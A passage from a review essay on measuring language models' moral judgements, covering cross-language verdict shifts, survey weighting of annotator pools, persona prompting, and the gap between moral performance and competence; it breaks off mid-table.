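When a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, the cause could be the language of the dilemma or the language the model writes its reasoning in. Most studies change both at once. Li and colleagues changed them separately, so a model might read a dilemma in English but reason about it in Chinese.

The researchers used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and translated each set into the other's language. Nine models completed all four combinations of dataset and language. An invented example shows how the researchers separated the two effects. Its figures are the share of verdicts that go against the writer.

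| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45% | 38% |
| Story in Chinese | 42% | 34% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the share by 7 points for the English stories and 8 for the Chinese ones, an average of 7.5. Changing the story language moves it by 3 and 4 points, an average of 3.5. The real results were similar. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5 and 3.3. Verdicts were usually more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

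Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language, but this holds only for the overall share. When they counted the individual verdicts that changed, the story language and the reasoning language changed similar numbers on the Reddit posts in every model, and the story language changed more on the Chinese dilemmas in seven of the nine models. Both results are possible if changing the story language makes some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so that the changes largely cancel out, while changing the reasoning language shifts more verdicts in the same direction. For someone asking about a single dilemma, the story language can matter just as much as the reasoning language.

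The instruction that set the reasoning language described the model as a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so it may also have worked as a persona. Telling models to apply English moral standards while answering in Chinese reduced the effect but did not remove it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter explanations tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some models did not follow the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among those that mostly did, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese dilemmas.

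The models seemed to keep the same moral priorities in English and Chinese. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral foundation in a story predicted a harsh verdict, and the order of the foundations barely changed between languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Reasoning in Chinese mainly made the models more lenient. The study covered only two languages, so it can't show whether this effect is specific to Chinese or would occur with any language other than English.

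The models looked more lenient than people in both collections. On average, they blamed the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit posts, compared with 53.6% for the forum, and in 29.7% of the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 50% for the human baseline. Neither human figure shows how often people normally assign blame. The forum usually clears more people than it condemns, so the 53.6% reflects which posts the researchers kept. The 50% comes from converting a multiple-choice benchmark's "right" answers into verdicts, not from judgements by the Chinese public. The difference between languages is more reliable than the gap between the models and either human baseline, because the same stories appear in both languages.

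### Do languages carry experience of institutions?

Powdthavee tested whether differences in institutions, a more specific explanation than culture, could account for differences between languages. Where officials are corrupt and the law is unreliable, people may come to see an informal payment as a sensible way to get a permit. If they write about it that way, a model trained on their writing might reproduce that attitude. Answers about bribery or tax evasion should then differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions.

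Powdthavee gave six models scenarios in nine languages and asked them to rate the acts from 1 to 5. He assigned each language one institutional score, based on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Danish had the best score and Bengali the worst. A single score is a rough summary for English, since interviewers also questioned many Kenyans and Nigerians in English.

In the first study, the scenarios mentioned the institutions openly, and none of the predictions held. Ratings varied between languages about as much for private matters, such as deceiving a friend, as for bribes and taxes. The prompt language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Powdthavee suspected that words such as "bribe" prompt a standard disapproving answer in every language, so the second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear.

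Ratings varied more between languages for the unclear versions than for the private dilemmas, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). But the main test, which Powdthavee had chosen in advance, compared the unclear versions with the open ones, and its result was inconclusive (p = 0.086). Across the 36 pairs of languages, differences in ratings correlated only weakly with differences in institutions (0.16), which could easily be chance.

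Without Chinese, the correlation rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033). Danish and Chinese were expected to be the furthest apart but were almost identical, and Chinese and Hindi were expected to be close but were not. Powdthavee suggests that Chinese may be an exception because Haslett and colleagues found a Western lean in Mandarin answers, and because DeepSeek, which was stricter than Western models about institutional scenarios in Mandarin, may be subject to political moderation. These reasons are plausible, but he removed Chinese only after seeing the data, and removing the worst-fitting language will nearly always strengthen a correlation. He treats the result as a hypothesis to test in a new study.

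The comparison includes no human judgements, so it can't show whether the models agree with people in the nine language communities. Even a strong correlation with the indices would not show that Danes and Bengalis rate these acts the way the models do in Danish and Bengali.

Powdthavee found a tiny language effect in the first study, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that verdicts changed with the language in 16% to 37% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Neither number uses a human baseline, so the baseline can't explain the conflict. An average rating can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions, and a yes-or-no verdict on a close case changes more easily than a rating. Some of the changes may also have little to do with language, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got different verdicts about a third of the time when they rearranged instructions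 in English.

### Lessons drawn from stories

People from different cultures may also take different lessons from the same story. Reading Aesop's fable of the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper, one person might conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested this with summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages. They translated every summary into all 14 languages and asked three people per version, recruited online by language and location, to write the moral, which gave 588 human answers.

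Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The researchers used software to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Five models' answers varied less across languages than people's did. Two small models' answers varied more, probably because the answers were poor. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

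Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural variety, but the human answers show little cultural variety. Answers from two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Answers from two people writing in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Almost all the variation was between individuals. Comparing human answers across languages also means comparing different people, whereas each model is compared with itself. The models may therefore be missing differences between individual readers, as they did with repeated verdicts on Reddit dilemmas, more than differences between countries. Several answers per language from each model would help to separate these two kinds of difference, but the models seem to have written only one.

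The baseline may also make human answers look more distinctive than they are. To keep out machine-written answers, the researchers discarded about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled a model's, and collected new ones. This may have removed some people who naturally write like a model, although the main results held when they put the discarded answers back.

In a separate survey, readers made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of story morals. They slightly preferred morals written by people from their own language and region to those written by people from elsewhere, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. Readers may like a moral for being general and well phrased, so their approval is poor evidence that a model has captured how people in their country read the story.

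## How the choice of annotators changes the result, and how to correct for it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a country's adults think it is wrong to move a frail parent into a care home. They recruit 100 people online, 80 under 40 and 20 aged 40 or over, although people under 40 make up only 45% of the country's adults. Of the younger annotators, 40% call the move wrong, and of the older ones, 70% do. That makes 32 + 14 = 46 "wrong" answers out of 100, so the majority label is "not wrong".

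### Weighting the pool

Post-stratification corrects for a mismatch like this after the researchers have collected the answers. They sort the annotators into groups and give everyone in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

Here $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the pool. Each younger annotator gets a weight of 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56 and each older one 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75, so an older annotator counts for nearly five younger ones. If $\bar{y}_g$ is the share of group $g$ that answers "wrong", the weighted share is

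$$\sum_g P_g\,\bar{y}_g = 0.45 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.70 = 0.565$$

The majority label is now "wrong", although nobody has changed their answer. The scores of three invented models change with it.

| | Raw pool | Weighted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people answering "wrong" | 0.46 | 0.565 |
| Majority label | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Model that always answers "wrong" | Misses the label | Matches the label |
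| Model that always answers "not wrong" | Matches the label | Misses the label |
| Total variation distance of a model that answers "wrong" 46% of the time | 0 | 0.105 |

The right weights depend on whom the researchers want to describe. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) warns that a weight comes from the survey as a whole and is not an attribute of a person. If the researchers wanted to describe only the users of the recruiting website, and 80% of those users were under 40, everyone's weight would be 1 and the raw share would need no correction.

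### When the mix of annotators matters

With two groups, the error in the raw share is the product of two differences:

$$(S_{\text{young}} - P_{\text{young}})(\bar{y}_{\text{young}} - \bar{y}_{\text{old}}) = 0.35 \times (-0.30) = -0.105$$

The error is zero if the pool has the right mix of ages or if the age groups agree. If 98% of each age group condemn a hit-and-run driver, any mix of ages will produce 98%. In a pool this young, every 10-point difference between the age groups moves the raw share by 3.5 points. This can reverse a label only when opinion is close to evenly split. At a raw share of 46%, the label reverses if older people call the act wrong at least 12 points more often than younger people do.

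The choice of annotators can greatly change a model's accuracy on contested cases but has little effect on its accuracy on a benchmark of obvious ones. Measures of distance between distributions of answers are more sensitive, because they usually change whenever the groups of annotators differ at all. A correlation across many acts won't change if older people are harsher than younger ones by the same amount on every act, because the wrong mix of ages then shifts all the average ratings equally.

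Recruiting more people in the same proportions hardly helps. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses the bias-adjusted effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample whose average would have the same expected squared error as the actual sample's average. For the unweighted care home pool, it is about 18. Expanding the pool to a million people with the same mix of ages would raise it only to about 22, because the 10.5-point error would remain.

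### What weighting costs

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers now count for a lot. Survey researchers often measure the loss with an approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) gives as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + CV(w)^2}$$

$CV(w)$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the care home pool, $CV(w)^2$ is 0.77, so the effective sample size is 100 / 1.77, or about 57. The weighted answers are about as precise as those of 57 randomly chosen people. With only 10 older annotators in the pool instead of 20, the effective sample size would be 31.

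The 95% interval around the weighted share is

$$0.565 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.565 \times 0.435}{57}}$$

or about 0.44 to 0.69. This includes 0.5, so the data don't establish which view the majority of the population holds. If three of the 14 older annotators who answered "wrong" had answered "not wrong", the weighted share would have been 0.48 and the label would have reversed again. A pool of 100 with the right mix of ages wouldn't have settled the question either. For the interval around 0.565 to exclude 0.5, the researchers would need about 225 people in the right proportions or about 400 in the original ones. With fewer people than that, they could compare a model's share of "wrong" answers with the whole interval instead of marking the model right or wrong.

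*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far a sample departs from a population, points out that weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group from the sample. For example, no calculation can recover the views of people in their seventies from the Social Chemistry labels.

Groups also become small quickly as researchers add characteristics, a limitation noted in *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, three levels of education and three political leanings make 360 combinations, and a pool of 100 annotators would leave most of them empty. Researchers can instead match each characteristic separately, but the sample may still have the wrong share of a combination that matters. In an example from *Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, college-educated women make up three eighths of a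 sample, and 80% of them support a policy, compared with 20% of everyone else. Support in the sample is therefore 42.5%. If college-educated women were only a quarter of the population, true support would be 35%, and the sample would overstate it even if its shares of women and of graduates were both right.

Like matching, weighting assumes that the people in the pool resemble others in their group. Suppose only 55% of all older adults would call the move wrong, and the younger annotators are typical of their age group. The true share is then 0.48, so the raw share of 0.46 was nearly right. Weighting has made the estimate worse and replaced a correct label with an incorrect one.

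### Rebalancing labels before training

An unrepresentative pool can also affect a model that developers train on its labels. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction called population-aligned instance replication. Developers calculate the usual weights, scale them, round them to whole numbers, and copy each label that many times. In the care home example, they would use each younger person's label once and each older person's label five times. Of the resulting 180 labels, 102 would be "wrong", a share of 0.567, very close to the weighted share.

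The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 human labels for offensive language and 12 for hate speech. They invented a population in which half the people were less likely to flag a tweet and half were more likely to, by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the version. The balanced training set had six labels per tweet from each half. One unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive half, and another had nine and three. The corrected set also had six and three, but counted the three twice. They then trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on each set.

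For offensive language, the correction worked well on calibration, measured as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of annotators who flagged the tweet. The gap stayed close to the balanced set's for the corrected set, but grew for the unbalanced sets as the difference between the two halves of the population increased. F1 scores hardly differed between the sets. A model whose probability for a tweet falls from 0.9 to 0.8 still flags it, so a score based on yes-or-no answers can miss the effect of a skewed pool of annotators.

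The method brought no clear improvement for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to how rarely annotators flagged hate speech and to the design of their simulation. The benchmark is probably also part of the problem, because the researchers compared predictions with the original annotators' rates, although the simulation had raised the average for rarely flagged tweets. For example, if 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech, then in the version with a 20-point shift the less sensitive half never flags it and the other half flags it 25% of the time, so the balanced labels average 12.5%. The first unbalanced set averages 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5%, so it looks better calibrated than the balanced set. This distortion disappears on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had flagged, and there the correction improved calibration for both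 offensive language and hate speech.

The simulation favoured the method because the researchers weighted by group, and group was the only cause of the differences between annotators. In practice, developers have to find out which characteristics affect both people's willingness to annotate and their labels. Weighting by an unrelated characteristic, such as handedness, would leave the bias in place and make the estimate less precise. Copying labels also adds no new opinions, so the corrected care home data still contain the views of only 20 older people.

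### Replacing one group of annotators with another

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares two groups of human annotators on the same texts. The annotators coded texts rather than making moral judgements, deciding, for example, whether a passage was about taxes, concerned gun control or used moral rhetoric. The researchers took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and labelled them using a written codebook for each study. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. The researchers also recruited 165 American crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts, nearly always from a single study.

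On those 20 texts, the models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models had the higher alpha in 11 of the 14 studies. On moral rhetoric, the task closest to moral classification, the gap was smaller, with an alpha of 0.40 for the models and 0.32 for the crowd workers.

A measure of agreement between two people is the same in both directions. The average score of 0.20 between the crowd workers and the researchers, three PhD students in political science, could therefore suggest that either group coded the texts badly, depending on whose labels are treated as correct. It doesn't establish which group read the texts correctly.

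The researchers are not a neutral reference either, because they had prepared the codebooks, with help from GPT-5.5, while the crowd workers were new to them. The researchers had no training or practice on the individual tasks, and they say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Overall agreement was also low partly because half of the 20 texts were chosen because the models disagreed on them most. Combining the researchers' labels by majority vote raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average over the full samples, so the way labels are combined affects the result here too.

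When annotators label themes, better instructions can partly substitute for a better pool of annotators. In one study, annotators judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers rewrote the codebook, their agreement with one another rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and the crowd workers also disagreed less among themselves. Education, political knowledge and news habits did not reliably predict how well a crowd worker agreed with the researchers, once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks. With about 11 workers per task, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

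### Is a more diverse pool enough?

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which discusses how to collect labels when annotators disagree, argues that diverse recruitment is not enough. One reason is that few people usually label each item. If three people from the original care home pool labelled each dilemma, 51% of the dilemmas would have no older annotator. In a pool with the right mix of ages, this would fall to 9%, but 73% of the dilemmas would still have no annotator from a group that made up a tenth of the pool.

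Majority voting is another, because it can discard a minority group's answers however carefully the researchers recruited that group.

A better pool of annotators also doesn't change the model being tested, which is relevant to a recent study of offensive comments. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined which annotators four small Llama and Qwen models resembled. They scored each human label by how badly it fitted the model's prediction, then summarised each annotator by the quartiles of these scores, the three values that divide them into four equal parts. They summarised the model the same way, but used only cases where its label matched no human label, and called this summary the ghost annotator. They then ranked the real annotators by their similarity to the ghost annotator and counted how many members of each demographic group fell in the nearest quarter.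 If demographic traits made no difference, about 25% of each group would be there.

The largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When Lai and colleagues built the ghost annotator from three other datasets, only 21% to 22% of these men were in the nearest quarter, the lowest share of the 10 groups for every model and dataset. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, 28% to 29%. The researchers conclude that adding annotators from a group is not enough to make models match it, and suggest that the models' training text underrepresents Sub-Saharan African views.

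The evidence for this is weak. A share of 21% or 22% means that about 36 of the 169 men were in the nearest quarter. Chance would give about 42, and a shortfall of six could easily be luck. The result recurs across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the shares are nearly identical in all of them, so the 12 results are far from independent. The pattern also did not hold when the ghost annotator came from the same dataset as the annotators. The share of these men in the nearest quarter then ranged from 13% for one Llama model to 27% for another, for which they were the second-closest of the 10 groups.

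Being near the ghost annotator may not mean agreeing with the model. The ghost annotator summarises cases in which the model disagreed with everyone, and one passage in the paper describes it as a way to find the moderators whom a model least resembles. The models had not learned from this pool, so the number of Sub-Saharan African men in it couldn't have influenced their answers. Recruiting more of these men would give a more precise estimate of how far a model's answers are from theirs, but the study didn't test whether training on their labels would bring the model closer.

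### Telling the model whom to imitate

Researchers with too few older annotators could use demographic prompting, a form of persona prompting, to have a model judge the care home case as an older person would, and weight its answers accordingly. This seems cheaper, but errors in the model's answers would carry over into the weighted share. If the model, answering as an older person, called the move wrong 90% of the time instead of 70%, the weighted share would be 0.675 instead of 0.565.

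Early results with demographic prompts were mixed. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested them on 17 models, all now superseded, using seven datasets on topics such as toxicity and sentiment. Adding a profile sometimes changed more than 80% of a model's answers and sometimes raised its accuracy by up to 8 points. But giving InstructGPT the real profiles of individual annotators raised its accuracy in predicting their labels only from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. Paraphrasing the prompt could change 35% of another model's answers.

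For five of the seven datasets, Beck and colleagues didn't know who the annotators were, so they used profiles from a different dataset. Accuracy still improved on some of these five. The improvement can't have come from knowledge of the annotators, since the profiles described other people. It more likely came from taking the majority answer over several profiles, which smooths out some of a model's erratic answers.

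Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on how offensive, polite or intimate a text is, so their results may not carry over to moral verdicts. They compared each model's probabilities for the five points of a scale with the distribution of ratings from each demographic group separately. To score the match, they divided the earth mover's distance between the two distributions by 4, its largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

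Without a profile, most of the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding profiles made little difference on average to the 12 models with further training to follow instructions, the kind behind most chatbots, but the effect differed by group. Profiles moved these models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, and further from women, Asian annotators and Black annotators. The largest loss was for Black annotators, at 0.033 over the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. The latter is like moving 30% of the model's answers one step further from the group's on the five-point scale. Telling a model to answer as a Black woman produced a larger loss, at 0.087.

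The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's offensiveness ratings differ from the average of all annotators and how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
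| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The profile exaggerated the real difference for Black annotators and produced one for women where there was almost none, which Occhipinti and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. Whether a profile improves the match with human ratings also depends on whether the model's ratings were too high or too low to begin with. On politeness, the models started well below the human average, at 0.38 compared with 0.58, so profiles that raised their ratings usually improved the match, even when the group rated texts as less polite than others did. An improvement after adding a profile may therefore be a general correction unrelated to the group.

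Eleven of the models also came in a version without the further training, and in these versions profiles moved the ratings closer to every group on average. This suggests that the further training causes the harm, although these versions started from a worse match and had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. All the models had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest current models may behave differently.

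Profiles based on values may work better than demographic ones. Russo and colleagues' value profiles brought models closer to the spread of Reddit verdicts, and Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past labels or stated values predicted their judgements better than their demographic traits did. Researchers still have to collect that information from people. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting is no substitute for recruiting annotators from the groups of interest.

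### What a study should report about its pool

Readers can only check or reweight a result if the researchers publish enough about the people behind it. For a study of moral judgements, that means at least:

- the target population, and how and when the researchers recruited the annotators
- the number of annotators in each group, including combinations of characteristics, and the number of answers per item from each group
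- characteristics likely to affect the answers, such as religion and politics, as well as age and sex
- the exact instructions, any training, and whether annotators could have used a language model
- each annotator's answers under an anonymous code, and the rule for combining them, including how it treats ties
- raw and weighted results, with the source of the population figures, the effective sample size and an interval

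A simple table of annotators' characteristics can show which groups are missing. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that its 61 evaluators came from 10 countries and ranged in age from 22 to 73. All of them had at least an undergraduate degree, so weighting their answers could not make the sample represent people without a degree.

*MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset about hate speech and morality, has much more detail about its annotators, who reported their income, religion, languages and political ideology and completed questionnaires on personality and moral foundations. Details like these would have helped Ren and colleagues, who found that coders differed in stable ways but couldn't investigate why. However, *MFTCXplain* had only one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, and one person can't represent all speakers of a language,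 however detailed their profile. Very detailed profiles can also make people in a small pool identifiable. Eckman and colleagues note that even publishing the weights may raise confidentiality concerns, so researchers may have to release broad categories or give access only on request.

Researchers should also choose the pool and the weights before they see how the models perform. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used only five human raters, all non-native speakers of English, but it describes their experience with the language and states that none had seen any model results. Its rules also forbid choosing between panels of raters after seeing those results. Without such a rule, a developer whose model answers "not wrong" to the care home question could leave the pool unweighted, while another whose model answers "wrong" could weight it by age.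 Both could then report that their model agrees with the majority.

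## What agreement with a crowd does and does not show

Even when researchers have recruited and weighted their annotators well, a high score shows only that a model agrees with those annotators on the cases tested. Whether it would agree with them on other cases depends partly on the reasons behind its judgements.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose the writer who refuses to pay for his brother's graduate school had once promised to help. One reader calls the refusal wrong because it breaks a promise, and another because it is disrespectful. They agree about this case, but if the writer had made no promise, only the first reader would have a reason to change their verdict.

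Machidon and colleagues compared the verdicts and reasons of people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label in 88.3% to 88.9% of the 500 cases, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 88.1%. These similar figures don't show that the models agree with people as well as people agree with each other, because matching a majority is easier than matching one person. If pairs from a group of three agree 88.1% of the time on a two-way label, all three agree in about 82% of cases, and the average member matches the majority in about 94%. A fair benchmark for the models is somewhat lower than 94%, because each annotator's own vote helps to decide the majority.

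The reasons matched less well. In the commonsense cases, the principles that a person and a model ticked had an overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.42 for two people. That difference is small, given how far two people are from full overlap. The score also falls when one side ticks more principles than the other. If a person ticks harm and a model ticks harm and respect, the overlap is only 0.5, even though they agree on the main point. The 0.35 covers all seven models, including four smaller ones, so it may not describe the three that did best on the verdicts.

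Random variation is less likely to explain why the three leading models were so similar to one another, with an overlap of 0.69. They cited respectfulness more often than people did (25.7% of the principles they chose, compared with 18.4%), and honesty and promise-keeping less often. Russo and colleagues found that models use a narrower range of values, which also suggests that models share habits of explanation that people don't.

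The annotators and models differed most clearly in the cases about excuses. In one, someone asks a driver whether he should be paying cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

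Machidon and colleagues describe this as moral overreach, because the models respond to the theft itself instead of to whether it matters to the toll. That description fits the example, but the form allowed only one classification, and a driver's theft can be both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll. Some of the difference may come from how people and models interpreted the form.

The ticked boxes also don't show what produced a verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. MINT Research describes a study by Samway and colleagues that used 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. If a model's reasons depend on when it gives them, some of those reasons probably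 didn't produce the verdict.

Changing the facts of the story is a better test. If a model condemns the refusal because of the promise, removing the promise should soften its verdict, whatever explanation it gives. Schröder and colleagues ran this kind of test by rewording scenarios. GPT-4o-mini approved of paying off debts even before feeding one's children, so its approval can't have depended much on who would be deprived.

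### Performance and competence

Philosophers distinguish giving acceptable moral answers (moral performance) from giving them for the right reasons (moral competence). In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues argue that current tests measure only performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their concern as a "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

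UAB Reporter (2026), a news publication of the university where one of the authors works, describes the tests they propose. Researchers would write questions that models can't have seen in training, such as a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They would also vary the details of each question. A competent model should recognise that planning a surprise party may make it acceptable to deceive a spouse, and that the day of the week makes no difference. The authors don't think a clever test can solve the problem of moral differences between cultures, and suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

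Even the meaning of "competence" is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack competence if it requires concern for others and responsibility for one's actions. Researchers usually test the narrower ability to recognise and use moral considerations. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, found persistent weaknesses in models' abductive moral reasoning. Abduction generally means reasoning from a particular case to its best explanation, whereas deduction applies a principle one already has.

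*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify morally relevant facts. Members of the public and six models responded to short scenarios by listing the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and saying what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

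The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published collections. The second used 12 new ones, which contained no morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score, $\beta$, so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The public's score is set at 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for spotting relevant features in the new scenarios, so the formula predicts that its answer would beat one from a member of the public 41% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for every model whose score clearly differed from the public's.

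| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published scenarios, no model did clearly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, Claude and Gemini did worse than people at weighing the features. But all six models did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

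Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests make the task much easier for models by including only the facts that matter. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Of the six models tested, all now old, three did about as well as people even on the new scenarios, and the other three were only moderately worse. The two experiments also used different stories and different judges, mostly from North America in the first and from Britain in the second. A cleaner test would give everyone the same stories, with and without the irrelevant details. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than most people gave.

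Kilov and colleagues also relied on a crowd, measuring the quality of moral reasoning by which answers members of the public preferred. Yet *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements.

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both papers, now thinks that the pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas with criteria from professional philosophers for what a good analysis should cover. Strong models' answers had scored only about 60% to 75% against these criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write their own criteria, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Four small models' lists covered 81% to 86%.

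Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check whether the philosophers' criteria followed the benchmark's rule against being too specific. GPT-5.4 and a second model rewrote 44% of the criteria, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

This result shows that a low score against an expert standard can partly reflect how the experts worded the standard, but it is weaker evidence that models reason well. A list can include most of the relevant points without showing how to weigh them, and more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test hardly separates them. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, so it doesn't contradict Kilov and colleagues' result for scenarios with irrelevant details.

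*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a test based on the structure of a model's judgements. The test needs no human baseline, so researchers would not have to decide which people to compare the model with. However, a model could do well on it by reasoning coherently from terrible values.

### Delphi and the step from description to advice

In "Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment" (2021), Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model trained on five collections of moral judgements. Delphi took a short description of an act and returned a verdict, such as "it's wrong". Its developers scored these verdicts against the human labels.

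Talat and colleagues objected that averaging a crowd's verdicts in this way turns a description of what people think into a prescription for what they should do. In the graduate school example, 60 of 100 readers say that refusing to pay is wrong. Developers turn this fact about the readers into the label "wrong" and train a model to reproduce it. When the writer then asks about his own case, the model's output is that he is in the wrong, with no mention of the readers or of the 40 who disagreed.

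*Governing AI through character* calls a similar process "moral compression", in which developers turn moral disagreement into a label, score or principle for training and evaluation. This also determines which disagreements can still affect the result.

The usual defence of such a system is that it only describes what people think. Two of Delphi's developers, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, had already separated description from prescription in *Scruples*. The defence works if the system answers "about 60% of the people we asked would call this wrong", but not if it answers "it's wrong", which most users would take as advice, whatever the developers intended.

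A crowd's verdicts also reflect the values of the people in it. Oh and Demberg cite research by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, for instance by putting personal autonomy above community and religion. This is unsurprising because American crowd workers supplied many of the labels in collections like those used to train Delphi, although the underlying model's training text may also have contributed.

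Kilov and colleagues object that predicting moral judgements isn't the same as reasoning morally. They compare Delphi to a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

The comparison assumes that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what people think. That is plausible for cruelty but less so for etiquette. Whether it is rude to arrive late depends largely on what the other guests expect, so accurate predictions of their reactions would provide most of the answer. A crowd's verdict is therefore more informative for some kinds of moral question than for others.

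### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, annotators compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the annotators prefer. The same distinctions apply when researchers use annotators' answers to test a model.

Under the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under the evidence account, they help designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority account, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The table shows how these roles affect the choice of annotators and the treatment of disagreement.

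| Role of annotators | Who should be in the pool | What disagreement means | May the majority outvote a minority? |
|---|---|---|---|
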